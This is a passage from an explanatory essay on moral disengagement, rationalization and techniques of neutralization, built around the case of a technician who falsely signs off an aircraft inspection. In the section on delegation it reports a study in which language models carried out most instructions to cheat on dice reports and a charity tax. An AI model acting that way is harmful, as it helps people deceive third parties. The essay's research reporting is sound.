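If Milgram is right, his participants displaced responsibility, whereas if Haslam and Reicher are right, the participants relied on moral justification, with science as the worthy purpose. Most of the results in the table fit both explanations, since a volunteer who takes over the orders can neither take responsibility nor represent science, and two experimenters who disagree do both badly. The telephone version perhaps fits displacement a little less well, because obedience fell by two thirds even though an experimenter on the telephone is just as responsible as one in the room.

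To separate the effect of responsibility from that of purpose, researchers have to vary who is responsible and keep the purpose the same. Harvey Tilker came close to this in 1970. His participants watched somebody else give the shocks and could step in. They were more likely to do so if he had told them they were responsible for the learner's welfare, especially when they could see and hear the learner suffer. Responsibility therefore seems to have an effect of its own. But Bandura notes of the same study that even a strong sense of responsibility restrains people only weakly when they do not see the harm.

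In 2016, Emilie Caspar and colleagues measured how strongly people feel that they caused an outcome. Participants pressed a key that could give another participant a small shock or take money from them, heard a tone, and estimated the delay between key and tone. People tend to perceive the delay as shorter when they feel that they caused the tone. Participants judged the delay to be longer when someone ordered them which key to press than when they chose freely. This suggests that an order weakens the feeling of having done something, at least in a laboratory and over fractions of a second. The result is far from showing that this feeling is what keeps people from cruelty.

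Bandura's position is closer to Haslam and Reicher's than one might expect. He argues that people who disowned all responsibility would work only while someone was watching, and that the most useful subordinates feel a strong duty to their superiors but no accountability for the effects of what they do. On this account, one of Milgram's teachers could have believed in the research, felt bound to see it through and regarded the learner's pain as the experimenter's responsibility. The remedy therefore depends on the person's motive. Telling the technician that he will answer personally for his entries might stop him if he is relying on his supervisor to take responsibility. If he believes in getting patients to surgery, he may sign anyway and think he is being brave.

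### When a group decides, and when the victims are "animals"

Bandura, Bill Underwood and Michael Fromson (1975) varied responsibility and the description of the victims in the same experiment. The participants acted as supervisors who could punish a group of problem solvers with electric shocks for poor answers, choosing the intensity on ten occasions. Again nobody received a shock. Some supervisors set the intensity alone, and others set it jointly as a team. One third of the supervisors heard, as if by accident, a humanizing description of the problem solvers, one third heard that they were like animals, and one third heard no description. The researchers also varied whether punishment improved the group's answers.

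Supervisors gave stronger shocks when the team decided than when they decided alone, and stronger shocks to the group described as "animals" than to the humanized group, with the undescribed group in between. The description had more effect than shared responsibility, and shocks were strongest when a team punished the "animals". The descriptions made no difference on the first occasion, but the differences between the groups grew over the following ones. When punishment made the answers worse, supervisors increased it sharply for the dehumanized group, apparently because they took the failure as further proof of how bad these people were.

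Unlike most experiments of the period, this one also recorded what participants said about their conduct. Supervisors who decided alone about humanized people rarely offered excuses and uniformly disapproved of punishment. Those who decided jointly about dehumanized people often justified punishment. People who excused their conduct also punished more harshly than people who disapproved of it. This is about as close as early work came to observing disengagement directly, but it does not show whether the excuses made the harsher shocks possible or only accompanied them.

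The result for group decisions also has a more innocent explanation. A supervisor who shares the decision has less control over the outcome and may press harder to be heard. The remark about animals denied that the victims were human, but it also showed the supervisors that somebody who had met the victims disliked them. *Animalistic slurs increase harm by changing perceptions of social desirability* reports experiments that separate these two effects. Animal comparisons made participants more willing to endorse harm to a group, but did not make them think its members lacked uniquely human traits. Participants instead thought the members had fewer good qualities and more bad ones, and this predicted the endorsement of harm. If the same was true in 1975, the supervisors may have punished people they considered nasty rather than less than human.

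### Handing the act to a machine

People who give orders can disown responsibility for an act, as can those who receive them, like Milgram's participants. Bandura observes that authorities rarely accept responsibility as openly as Milgram's experimenter did. Instead, they hint, avoid asking obvious questions and arrange not to be told, which protects them from blame and preserves their self-respect. The technician's supervisor, who wanted the jet out by six "whatever it took", never mentioned a false signature, so he and the technician can each regard the other as responsible for it.

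Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, tested how this works when the subordinate is a machine. Participants saw ten die rolls on a screen and received one cent for each point reported, so they could earn more by over-reporting. In the first study, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or delegated the reporting to a simple program in one of three ways. Some wrote explicit rules for which number to report for each roll. Some chose the examples the program would learn from. Others set a seven-position dial ranging from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit". A second study let 801 people choose whether to delegate.

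| How people reported | Share who were fully honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | about 95% |
| Wrote explicit rules for the program | about 75% |
| Chose training examples | about 50% |
| Set a general goal on the dial | about 15% |

The figures were nearly the same in both studies. Köbis and colleagues interpret the pattern in terms of how morally uncomfortable cheating feels, since someone who sets a dial toward profit never has to say, even to himself, that the program should lie. They also connect the pattern to theories of moral disengagement.

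The fall from 95 to 75 percent surprised the researchers, and it may be the more telling result for displacement of responsibility. A participant who writes "if the die shows 1, report 6" has stated the lie explicitly, so vagueness cannot be what made lying easier. Having someone else carry out the instruction seems to have been enough to make some people more willing to lie.

The lowest figure is harder to interpret. Only one of the dial's seven positions counted as honest, so a participant who set it without thinking would have been honest about 14 percent of the time, close to the observed rate. The researchers' alternative measure, the average number reported, has a similar problem, because leaving the dial in the middle also inflates the reports. Many participants may have failed to notice that the setting involved honesty, rather than deciding to cheat. Bandura's theory allows for that,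 since standards restrain people only when something activates them, but carelessness over a possible gain of 25 cents is very different from justifying a wrong to oneself. The researchers also asked participants about their moral emotions but could not clearly interpret the answers, so there is no direct evidence that delegation reduced guilt.

People also asked for about as much cheating from machines as from humans. When 390 participants wrote their instructions in ordinary language, about a quarter requested some cheating, whether they were writing to a human or to a language model. In a later version, participants reported earnings and owed a 35 percent tax on them, which went to the Red Cross. On average, they wanted machines to declare 83 percent of the income and human agents to declare 85 percent.

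Human agents carried out roughly 25 to 40 percent of the requests for full cheating, even though they lost money by refusing. The language models, which dated from 2023 and 2024, carried out about 60 percent in the tax version and 95 percent with the dice. So most people did not use a stranger's instruction as an excuse to lie. The stranger had no real authority, like the volunteer who took over giving the orders in Milgram's laboratory.

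Delegation does not always make people behave worse. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports more cooperation in a game in which a group must contribute enough to avert a shared loss. It also describes an earlier experiment by Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber in which people who had to share money through an agent tended to choose the agents who gave away the least, which let them be stingy without having to refuse anyone. The effect of delegation probably depends on whether the task involves something people would rather not be seen, or see themselves, doing.

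### Minimizing the harm

People disregard or distort the consequences of their actions when they avoid learning about the harm they cause, minimize it, or, if neither works, discredit the evidence of it. Bandura and colleagues cite 1960s experiments in which people who had agreed to do something harmful remembered what they had been told about its benefits better than what they had been told about the damage.

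The mechanism is easiest to use at a distance. Milgram placed the learner progressively closer to the participant in four conditions. When participants could only hear him pound on the wall, 65 percent gave the maximum shock, and 62.5 percent did when they could hear his voice. The share fell to 40 percent when he was in the same room and to 30 percent when they had to press his hand onto the shock plate.

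Most rule violations are further removed from harm and victims than these examples. Speed limits, inspection schedules, tax declarations and rules on handling personal data mainly limit risks or protect records that strangers rely on, so a person who breaks one, like the technician, usually sees neither harm nor victim. If he believes that nothing will come of his act, he hardly needs to displace responsibility or make other excuses. Playing down the risk is therefore the main excuse in such cases, and he can believe it without help from a supervisor, a group or a worthy cause.

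The belief that breaking a rule does no harm can also seem to be supported by experience. Suppose a technician has skipped the inspection of a fitting fifty times and never heard of a leak. If the fitting leaks once in a thousand times, the chance of such a clean record is 95 percent. If it leaks once in a hundred times, the chance is still about 60 percent. Fifty good outcomes are therefore weak evidence about which risk he is running. The calculation also assumes that someone would have told him about every leak, but a small one might go unnoticed for months.

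The technician may be right about the single flight, so his low estimate does not show that he is disengaging. How he treats information is a better sign. If he honestly thinks the check is pointless, he would be glad to see the leak records for that fitting and might ask the manufacturer to lengthen the inspection interval. If he is protecting himself, he will avoid the records or say that the people who keep them don't understand the job.

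### Dehumanizing and blaming the victim

Dehumanization means denying other people human qualities, so that their suffering or claims no longer trouble the person who harms them. Bandura's examples come mostly from war and persecution. In an office or a hangar, the nearest equivalent is treating people as parts of a procedure, as the technician does when he calls the auditors robots.

The effect of dehumanization may depend on why people do harm. In 2017 Tage Rai, Piercarlo Valdesolo and Jesse Graham distinguished instrumental violence, which people use as a means to an end, from moral violence, which they inflict because they think the victim deserves it. According to Chicago Policy Review's *How Our Perceptions of Victims’ Humanity Increases Some Violence, But Not All*, dehumanizing the victims increased instrumental violence, while the evidence about moral violence was inconclusive. FORRT's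 *Dehumanization increases instrumental violence, but not moral violence*, an entry in a catalog of replications, lists one repetition of the study, from 2024, as successful. The distinction makes sense, because people who want to punish someone need to see that person as capable of guilt. Most rule-breaking at work is instrumental, so if people there dehumanize others at all, they probably do it to make them easier to disregard.

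Attribution of blame means seeing the victim, or the circumstances, as the real cause of one's act. It differs from displacement because the person blamed gave no order. Bandura notes that either side in a long quarrel can pick out something the other did, call it the beginning, and describe its own later acts as self-defense. He also warns that onlookers who see a victim held partly responsible tend to think less of the victim, and that the victim may come to agree with them.

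People need a suitable target to blame. In the experiment on school bullying, participants blamed a mean victim much more than a likable one, by about 1.0 standardized units, an even larger effect than the one on moral justification. The difference in dehumanization was only about 0.3. The technician has no such victim and instead blames whoever planned the twenty-minute slot. He may be entirely right about the planner and still be at fault for the signature.

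### When the order was real

Sometimes the supervisor really did give the order. Suppose he explicitly told the technician to sign or lose his job, and the technician has children and no savings. The technician then has a genuine excuse. Many people would blame him less than a man who signed to get home early, and they would blame the supervisor a great deal. Soldiers who receive unlawful orders can make the same plea in much graver cases.

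An order can be a good reason for acting and not just an excuse. If a senior colleague tells a trainee that a new procedure has abolished the inspection, and the trainee has no reason to doubt it, he is not knowingly breaking a rule when he signs. Subordinates should also defer to orders on many matters, because their superior knows more or because somebody has to decide.

The technician's case is different because he knows that the entry is false. The threat explains why he gave in and reduces his blame, but he is still responsible along with the supervisor. A person does not become less responsible merely because someone else is responsible too. Two people who plan a theft together, for example, are each responsible for all of it. Displacement depends on overlooking this. The technician is right that the supervisor is to blame, but he treats that as if it settled whether he should sign.

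How he uses the freedom the order leaves him is some evidence of how he is thinking. A man who signs under threat but still regards the act as his own will probably feel bad, and might quietly tell the pilot, inspect the fitting the next time the jet comes in, or keep a note of the order. A man who has displaced the responsibility has no reason to do any of this, and may sign the next time without being asked.

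Someone who says he was only one of forty may also be stating a fact. If forty technicians each skip the inspection 25 times a year, together they skip it a thousand times, and on the earlier figure one aircraft leaves with a leak. Each technician's share is 0.025 of a leaking aircraft, which is small but not zero. If the leak might kill four people, even a fortieth of that harm is more than most people would accept in exchange for the roughly seventeen hours saved by skipping 25 inspections.

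The case is harder when his own part makes no difference. Forty people vote on a motion to stop the inspections, and he says truthfully that it would have passed without him. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that in such cases a person should also ask whether he belongs to a group whose members together do the harm, since otherwise each of the forty could be blameless for something they all chose. Not everyone accepts this, and someone who thinks that only the effects of his own act count can reject it in good faith. Even so, the technician can seldom know in advance that his vote won't matter. If everyone in the meeting is privately uneasy and waiting for somebody else to object, one objection may be enough to change the result.

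## How rationalizing differs from similar ideas and from a sound exception

More than thirty years before Bandura settled on the name moral disengagement, two American sociologists, Gresham Sykes and David Matza, listed the excuses juvenile delinquents make to themselves. Their list includes an excuse that Bandura's list lacks, and it suits rule-breaking particularly well.

### Techniques of neutralization

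A leading theory of youth crime in the 1950s held that delinquents live in a subculture whose values are roughly the reverse of respectable ones. Sykes and Matza (1957), in *Techniques of Neutralization*, doubted this. They argued that young thieves who believed stealing was right would be indignant when caught, but many seem ashamed. Delinquents also often admire honest people and tend to spare certain victims, such as friends. Sykes and Matza admitted that much of the evidence about guilt was impressionistic, but they concluded that delinquents are at least partly committed to the ordinary rules. They wanted to explain why people break laws they believe in.

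Sykes and Matza begin with the exceptions that ordinary rules have. The rule against killing does not protect an enemy soldier in combat, but it does once he is a prisoner. Criminal law likewise recognizes defenses such as necessity, compulsion and self-defense. Sykes and Matza argue that delinquents unknowingly stretch these defenses to cover acts that the law does not excuse. They call the resulting justifications "techniques of neutralization" because the justifications neutralize the disapproval that delinquents would otherwise expect from themselves and others.

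| Technique | What the offender claims | Bandura's counterpart | The technician's version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denial of responsibility | Forces outside him caused the act, such as an accident, bad company or a poor neighborhood | Displacement and diffusion of responsibility | "On this schedule, nobody could do it properly." |
| Denial of injury | Nobody was really hurt | Disregard or distortion of consequences | "The jet landed, didn't it?" |
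| Denial of the victim | The victim deserved it, or there is no victim to speak of | Attribution of blame, dehumanization | "Who exactly did I cheat? Nobody reads those cards." |
| Condemnation of the condemners | The people who object are hypocrites, or corrupt | None | "Half of those auditors did the same when they worked on the floor." |
| Appeal to higher loyalties | He owed it to his friends or his group | Moral justification, in part | "I wasn't going to let my crew take the blame for a late departure." |

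Ribeaud and Eisner (2010), in *Are Moral Disengagement, Neutralization Techniques, and Self-Serving Cognitive Distortions the Same?*, compared Bandura's mechanisms of moral disengagement with Sykes and Matza's five techniques of neutralization and found them broadly congruent. Bandura's list is fuller on how people redescribe an act. It includes advantageous comparison, which has no counterpart among the five techniques. Euphemism is only implicit in Sykes and Matza, who mention vandals who speak of "mischief" and car thieves who speak of "borrowing". Bandura's moral justification covers any worthy purpose, while Sykes and Matza's higher loyalties are to a small group such as a gang or a circle of friends. Bandura also explains in more detail how the expectation of guilt normally restrains people, which is what the excuses switch off. Sykes and Matza give as much attention to other people's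 disapproval as to a person's own.

Bandura's list does not include condemnation of the condemners. The technician who calls the auditors robots uses dehumanizing language against people who might object, rather than against victims. The attack shifts attention from his signature to their failings. This excuse suits rule-breaking, which often has an enforcer but no visible victim.

Sykes and Matza also suggested that when victims are absent, unknown or too abstract to picture, a person may be barely aware of them, as the technician is of the strangers who rely on his record, and may never think of the standard that protects them. Bandura later made the same idea central to his theory.

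Ribeaud and Eisner then tested whether questionnaires from the different traditions measure the same thing. They gave 142 children near Zurich, aged about ten, items from two questionnaires on moral disengagement, one on neutralization and one on self-serving thinking errors, a related idea from work with young offenders. Correlations between the four scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.77, and a single underlying factor accounted for 70 percent of their variance. The researchers concluded that the concepts converge in practice as well as in theory.

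That conclusion seems fair for fights and bullying among children. But the researchers had removed the four items on euphemism as unsuitable for children, and they dropped the items on responsibility one by one, mostly for poor fit. The final 16-item questionnaire has no items of either kind, so it provides little evidence about whether "the supervisor told me to" belongs to the same family as "he deserved it".

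### Four neighboring ideas

If a trainee asked him, the technician would still say that false signatures are wrong. That answer helps distinguish moral disengagement from four similar ideas.

Cognitive dissonance is the discomfort people feel when an act does not fit their beliefs and desires. The psychologist Leon Festinger proposed the idea and thought that people often relieve the discomfort by changing what they believe or want, since they cannot undo the act. In *Rationalization is rational*, Cushman (2020) writes that people who choose between two things they value about equally, such as a toaster and a radio, afterwards value the chosen one more and the other less. Dissonance is a wider idea than moral disengagement because it also covers choices like this one, which are not moral. Reducing dissonance can also change the standard itself. A technician might come to believe that signatures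 are a formality, and he would then tell the trainee so.

Moral licensing means treating earlier good deeds as permission to do something bad. Suppose the technician stayed until midnight twice last week to finish other people's inspections and now feels he has earned an easy evening. He would still tell the trainee that false signatures are wrong, and he doesn't need to call his own something else or blame anyone for it. In experiments Benoît Monin and Dale Miller published in 2001, people who were first given a chance to reject sexist statements were then more willing to favor a man for a job. Later attempts to replicate licensing effects have had mixed results.

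Ethical fading, a term that Ann Tenbrunsel and David Messick introduced in 2004, means that a person stops noticing the moral side of a choice. The technician sees only a scheduling problem and solves it. If the trainee asked the question just as he was signing, he would be startled, whereas a morally disengaged technician would have an answer ready. The two ideas overlap when a euphemism keeps someone from noticing the moral issue.

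Normalization of deviance happens when a group's breaches become its normal practice. The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed the idea in her study of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986. Engineers and managers had accepted damage to the booster rockets' seals that the design did not allow for, and each safe return made the damage look more acceptable. Similarly, if everyone in a hangar has for years signed off inspections without looking, a newcomer learns that signing doesn't require looking. He would tell a trainee "That's how we do it". The technicians who started the practice may have needed excuses, but he would have little self-censure to switch off.

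### Excuses that are also good reasons

Sykes and Matza's comparison with legal defenses implies that an excuse usually has a sound counterpart. Moral justification corresponds to necessity, displacement of responsibility to obeying a lawful order, and blaming the victim to self-defense. A mild word may be the correct term, a comparison of harms may include every option, and a low estimate of the harm may be accurate. Relying on other people is sound when the task is their duty, as when a pilot trusts a mechanic's signature without opening the panel. Dehumanization has the weakest counterpart. A surgeon may have to stop thinking of her patient as a person while she cuts, but she does it for the patient's sake and does not deny that the patient's pain matters.

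A rationalization is a justification that a person produces because it permits something they want to do, not because the evidence supports it. The definition depends on why the person produced the justification, so nobody can identify a rationalization from its wording alone.

Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, describes how people produce such justifications. Motivated reasoning here means starting from a wanted conclusion and picking or weighing considerations to reach it. Kunda contrasts this with reasoning that aims at an accurate conclusion, whatever it may be. People who want to be accurate use the methods they consider most appropriate, while people who want a particular conclusion use those they consider most likely to yield it.

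In Kunda's account, people who want to reach a particular conclusion cannot believe just anything. They try to construct a justification that would persuade a dispassionate observer. They search their memory for facts and rules that support the conclusion, sometimes combine these into new beliefs, and draw the conclusion only if they find enough support. The process feels objective to them because they do not notice that they are retrieving only part of what they know, or that they could perhaps have justified the opposite conclusion.

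The technician accurately remembers fifty dry fittings and the shops where people sign from the break room. He does not remember the training photograph of a burned engine bay, which would have come to mind at once if he had been arguing with a lazy colleague. Kunda's account also explains why he would not sign if fuel were dripping on the floor, since he could not then find a justification that even he would accept.

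Rationalization and moral disengagement overlap only in part. A man who persuades himself that he needs an expensive car because it is safer is rationalizing, but he may not be going against any moral standard. Moral disengagement can also happen without reasoning, as when a technician picks up the euphemism "closing out the paperwork" from his colleagues. According to the lecture notes in *Moral Disengagement*, reasoning is probably central to moral justification, displacement of responsibility and attribution of blame, whereas a euphemism may simply change what a person notices.

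A rationalization can also turn out to be right. Suppose the technician wants to go home, seizes on the patient as an excuse and checks nothing, but the patient really would have died if the jet had left late. Letting it leave was then a sound exception, because the reason for it would survive impartial checking, even though he accepted that reason only because he wanted to go home. Someone who reasons honestly from wrong figures can also make an unsound exception without rationalizing. A test for whether a person is rationalizing may therefore be useless for judging whether the exception is sound, and vice versa.

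### The case that rationalizing is useful

Fiery Cushman, a psychologist at Harvard, thinks rationalizing is useful. By his definition, a person rationalizes after acting, by constructing the beliefs and desires that would have made the act rational and then adopting them. In his view, much behavior comes from instinct, habit and social norms rather than from reasoning. Evolution, experience and culture have adapted these influences to people's needs, so they contain information that a person's reasoning may lack. People can extract some of that information by asking what belief would make sense of their own behavior. Cushman calls the result a useful fiction, because the belief did not cause the act but may well be true.

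One of his examples comes from Fiji, where a taboo forbids pregnant and nursing women to eat certain seafood. Most of the forbidden kinds are toxic, but the women do not know precisely which ones or why, and most avoid the food simply because of the taboo. A woman who rationalizes her avoidance may conclude that the food is dangerous, which is largely correct, and then keep it away from her baby and from sick people. Similarly, an experienced technician in a hangar might recheck a fitting he has already passed and tell himself that it looked slightly wet. He may have invented the wetness, but the habit that made him recheck could be a response to something real.

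The argument works less well for a skipped inspection. The technician got into the habit of signing without looking because it gets him home sooner, and leaks are so rare that experience will hardly ever correct it. If he asks what belief would make sense of his behavior, he will conclude that the inspection is pointless. That belief reflects the time the habit saves him, not the condition of the fuel lines. Cushman accepts that rationalizing sometimes misleads people. He claims only that it improves biological fitness on average, which is different from making people fair to passengers.

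Altay and Mercier (2020) agree that rationalizing is a biological adaptation but see no evidence that it helps people reason or decide better. They think it serves to manage people's reputations, and that it affects their behavior because their peers hold them accountable. Thomas and Sarnecka object that rationalizing sometimes leads to more adaptive decisions by making people's beliefs less accurate. Stafford's *Evidence for the rationalisation phenomenon is exaggerated* challenges the evidence for the phenomenon itself.

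Cushman allows that people also rationalize to persuade others, and that someone who believes his own excuse may be more convincing. His account and Altay and Mercier's could both be partly right. For rule-breaking at work, the reputational account seems to fit better. If so, the technician would choose the excuse his colleagues are most likely to accept, and he would need a better one if they were harder to convince.

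### Telling a rationalization from a sound exception

Five tests can help distinguish a rationalization from a sound exception. None is decisive, but they fail in different circumstances, so a reason that passes several deserves more trust than one that passes only the easiest.

#### Reversing the reason

A person who accepts a reason on its merits should also accept it when it supports something he does not want. The technician says his supervisor's instruction settles the matter. Suppose the supervisor had instead told him to stay until midnight and do the inspection twice, which no rule requires. If he would have answered by quoting the manual, he thinks the supervisor's word is final only when the instruction suits him.

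One weakness is that he has to imagine his own reaction, and his wish to be in the right will influence what he imagines. Experimenters can avoid this by hiding which side the evidence favors. *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025) describes an experiment by Celniker and Ditto in which participants judged the methods of a fictitious policy study, some knowing its result and others not. The technician could do something similar by deciding, before he opens the records, how many leak-free inspections would justify a longer interval.

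Even if he does treat the two directions differently, a wish need not be the cause. A technician who has seen fifty dry fittings has good reason to doubt a report of a leak. People often already believe what they want to be true, so they may reject unwelcome evidence because it conflicts with their wishes or with what they know. Hutmacher and colleagues call this the observational equivalence problem. Celniker and Ditto also asked participants about their beliefs and wishes separately, and both contributed to biased judgments.

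It can also be correct to require stronger reasons for one choice than for another. A supervisor's word may be enough to add a safety check but not enough to drop one, because an unnecessary check only takes extra time. The test misses someone who is lax about everything and would accept a colleague's excuse as readily as his own. Researchers can apply the test more strictly to AI systems than to people, since they can give the same system the same choice with the reason reversed.

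#### Whether the reason came before the wish

The technician has reason to distrust his doubts about the inspection if they first occurred to him while the jet was waiting. If he had written to the manufacturer last spring that this fitting never leaks and needs fewer inspections, those doubts would not depend on tonight's hurry.

In experiments by Philip Tetlock, which Kunda reviews, participants were less prone to several biases if they learned, before seeing the information, that they would have to justify their judgments to other people. Learning this after seeing the information, but before giving their judgment, made no difference. A hangar might therefore get better reasons by asking its technicians, before any emergency, which inspections they would postpone for a dying patient and what evidence they would want first.

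This test is too strict for real emergencies, which produce the reason and the wish at the same moment, as with a patient whose needs nobody could have foreseen. It is also too lenient toward excuses people learn from others. Sykes and Matza thought that juveniles become delinquent by learning techniques of neutralization. In the same way, a new technician may hear "that fitting never leaks" on his first day, and when he needs the excuse years later, it will feel like a settled opinion. People also cannot reliably date their own thoughts, and researchers who study whether justifications generally come before violations face the same difficulty.

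#### Whether the person tells the rule's owner

The owner of a rule is whoever has the authority to change it or grant an exception. For the fuel-line inspection, that is the operator and the aviation authority. The technician fails this test more clearly than the others. His false signature is useful to him only if its readers believe it, so he cannot explain it to them and still rely on it. Someone who pleads necessity in court has to admit the act and persuade other people that it was necessary, whereas the technician decided for himself that his act was justified.

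Condemnation of the condemners gives people an easy excuse for failing this test. Someone who believes the auditors care only about signatures can conclude that there is no point in explaining anything to them.

Sometimes, though, there is no point in telling the people in charge of a rule that someone is breaking it. If they are the wrongdoers, telling them only helps them stop whoever is resisting. A family that hides refugees from a secret police force owes the police no explanation. People resisting in this way may still be able to tell someone else, such as a regulator or a journalist, or be willing to defend the act publicly once the danger has passed. An emergency may also leave no time to tell anyone until afterwards.

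A bad reason can also pass the test. The supervisor wants the jet gone as much as the technician does and might approve. If Altay and Mercier are right that rationalizations serve reputation, people will disclose them more readily than other reasons. An audience does not always improve reasoning either. Kunda cites an experiment in which people who expected to justify their predictions were more easily swayed by irrelevant information than people who did not.

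#### Whether the facts check out

The technician's reason contains claims that somebody could check. A call to the hospital would establish how long the surgeons can wait, and the maintenance log would show whether the fitting has leaked before. If he had time to call and did not, he may have wanted to avoid learning that the surgeons could wait another hour.

But a reason can consist entirely of true statements and still mislead, because motivated reasoners can often make their case by choosing which facts to mention. The technician might correctly say that the log shows no leaks from the fitting, but leave out that a colleague replaced it last week with one from a different supplier. Anyone who checks only what he says will miss this. The checker has to know what he should have mentioned, which takes expertise and time.

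False statements do not prove rationalization either, since a conscientious trainee may have believed a colleague who was wrong. In urgent cases, the most important claim is often a prediction. The doctors can estimate whether the patient would survive a forty-minute delay, but nobody can verify their estimate in time to help the technician decide.

#### How much else the reason would permit

"There's a patient on that aircraft" applies to every flight on which an air ambulance carries a patient, and to the brake check as much as the fuel line check. Suppose the operator makes 300 such flights a year, each flight requires twenty checks, and each check finds a dangerous fault once in a thousand times. If the technician skips one check on one flight, the chance of missing a fault is 0.1 percent. If he and his colleagues skip all twenty, it is about 2 percent (1 − 0.999²⁰). If they did this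 on all 300 flights, about six flights a year would leave with a dangerous fault. The technician would never accept that, so the patient cannot be his whole reason. He should be able to say what makes this check on this night different.

The technician can make any reason narrow by adding enough details, such as a heart patient, a Tuesday and a fitting on the left side. The details count only if they bear on the purpose of the rule. If another technician inspected the fitting yesterday, a leak is less likely tonight, but the day of the week makes no difference. Many details are less clear than these, and the technician has to judge them while the jet is waiting and he wants to go home.

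A reason can be sound even if it permits a great deal. Self-defense, for example, is a sound justification that is available to everyone. If the inspection has found nothing in a hundred thousand attempts, "it never finds anything" is a good reason to skip it on every flight, and the manufacturer should probably abolish it. But that does not justify a technician secretly skipping it.

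## Whether the justification causes the violation

If the technician had never thought of the patient, Bandura's theory predicts that he would probably have left the line blank, because he would have expected to feel like a liar. If he would have signed anyway, thinking of the patient may have eased his guilt afterward, but it did not cause him to sign. Researchers cannot observe what he would have done without the justification, so most of them have instead asked many people which excuses they accept and compared the answers with how those people behave.

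### Measuring a readiness to accept excuses

People taking a moral disengagement questionnaire rate how far they agree with various excuses for bad conduct. The total score measures propensity to morally disengage, a person's general readiness to accept such excuses. Bandura and colleagues developed their questionnaire by testing a larger pool of statements on 815 pupils. They reworded the ambiguous statements and dropped any that did not fit with the others about the same mechanism of moral disengagement. Children rated each of the final 32 statements on a three-point scale.

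The main study, published in 1996, covered 799 pupils aged 10 to 15 at four public schools in one community near Rome. Mothers and teachers rated each child's behavior, and classmates circled the names of three children who fought a lot. The children and their mothers also filled in a checklist of delinquent acts, including theft, cheating, lying, truancy and drug use. The older pupils said how guilty they would feel after misbehaving and whether they would want to make amends.

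Boys accepted more excuses than girls, but age and family background made no difference. The answers were only loosely related to each other. Bandura and colleagues ran a factor analysis, which looks for underlying tendencies that could account for the pattern of answers, and found a single factor that explained 16.2 percent of the variance. If the 32 statements had nothing in common, a factor would explain about 3 percent, so the children did differ in their general readiness to accept excuses. But more than four fifths of the variation came from particular statements or from chance.

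The total score was still fairly reliable (0.82, where 1 is perfect) because chance errors tend to cancel out over 32 statements. With that many statements, a reliability of 0.82 implies an average correlation of only about 0.12 between any two of them. A child who thinks it is fine to "borrow" a bicycle without asking is therefore only slightly more likely than others to blame the teacher when pupils misbehave.

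Among the older pupils, the total score correlated at 0.45 with self-reported delinquency, which would account for about a fifth of the variation in delinquency. The correlation fell to 0.27 when their mothers reported the delinquency. Self-reports may inflate the correlation because a candid child may admit both to accepting excuses and to stealing, while mothers' reports would lower it because mothers do not know everything their children do.

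Bandura and colleagues also calculated separate correlations for the four groups of mechanisms:

| Group of mechanisms | A statement from the questionnaire | Correlation with delinquency | Correlation with aggression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recasting the act | "Taking someone's bicycle without their permission is just 'borrowing it.'" | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| Obscuring responsibility | "Kids cannot be blamed for misbehaving if their friends pressured them to do it." | 0.19 | 0.16 |
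| Misrepresenting consequences | "Teasing someone does not really hurt them." | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Blaming or dehumanizing victims | "Kids who get mistreated usually do things that deserve it." | 0.39 | 0.33 |

The low figures for responsibility are surprising after Milgram's experiments, but the statements may explain them. One is that children who live under bad conditions cannot be blamed for behaving aggressively, and a kind, law-abiding child could agree with that out of fairness to others. Disowning responsibility was among the excuses the children accepted most readily, so we can probably learn little about any one child from whether they accepted it.

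### The causal model and its rivals

Bandura and colleagues examined causes with a path model, in which researchers draw arrows from supposed causes to supposed effects, estimate the strength of each arrow from the correlations, and check how well the whole model reproduces the data. In their model, disengagement leads to delinquency both directly and indirectly, by making children less considerate, less troubled by guilt, and more inclined to lose their temper and brood over grievances.

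With data from 659 of the older pupils, they estimated that disengagement had a direct effect of 0.20 on delinquency and an indirect effect of 0.23. An effect of 1 would mean that delinquency rises by one standard deviation for each standard deviation of disengagement. These add up to 0.43, although the paper gives the total as 0.45. All the factors in the drawing together explained 31 percent of the variance in delinquency. For fighting and insults, the direct arrow disappeared, and disengagement seemed to work only through the other factors.

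The researchers compared this model with two others that both started from an aggressive temperament. In one, disengagement, low guilt and delinquency were all merely effects of that temperament. In the other, temperament worked partly through disengagement. On an index where 1 is a perfect fit, these models scored 0.71 and 0.80 for delinquency, against 1.00 for the preferred one. The comparison is less decisive than it looks, because the rival models had fewer paths between variables, which usually makes a model fit worse.

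Neither rival model included an effect of delinquency on disengagement. A boy might steal a bicycle first and only then decide that careless owners are to blame. The Rome researchers asked the children which excuses they accepted, but they collected all the answers within several days, so the data cannot rule out this order. For that reason they advised some caution about the causal analysis and relied on earlier laboratory experiments for the direction of the effect. In most of those experiments, however, the experimenters knew what came first but not what participants told themselves.

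### A short scale for adults

Moore, Detert and colleagues (2012) developed a scale for adults in *Why Employees Do Bad Things*, since statements about teasing and gangs do not suit them. They tried 74 statements on 454 full-time workers and, after a further study, settled on eight, one for each mechanism. One is that people should not be held accountable for questionable things an authority figure told them to do. The eight-item scale agreed closely with versions two and three times as long, but it gives only a total score, so it cannot show whether someone tends to blame the boss or the victim.

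Four further studies tested whether the score predicted misconduct after the researchers had allowed for other traits and for people's wish to look good.

| Participants | Misconduct | What else the researchers allowed for | What the scale added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 272 American students | Cheating, lying and stealing, as they reported a month later | Machiavellianism, moral identity, empathy | Explained variance rose from 8 to 11 percent |
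| 304 MBA students | Saying they would send a client a misleading fax for their boss | Level of moral reasoning, idealism, relativism | The odds were 2.15 times as high for each extra point |
| 250 American students | Choosing to blame a subordinate for an error to save their own bonus | Proneness to guilt and to shame | The odds were 1.93 times as high for each extra point |
| 141 employees | Acts such as falsifying receipts, as supervisors and coworkers reported | An older, 15-item questionnaire on moral disengagement | A further 3 percent of variance (supervisors) or 10 percent (coworkers) |

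Moore and colleagues combined the four studies and found a corrected correlation of 0.36 between moral disengagement and misconduct. An earlier review had found 0.27 for Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate people for one's own ends), the strongest of the traditional predictors, though the margins of error overlap.

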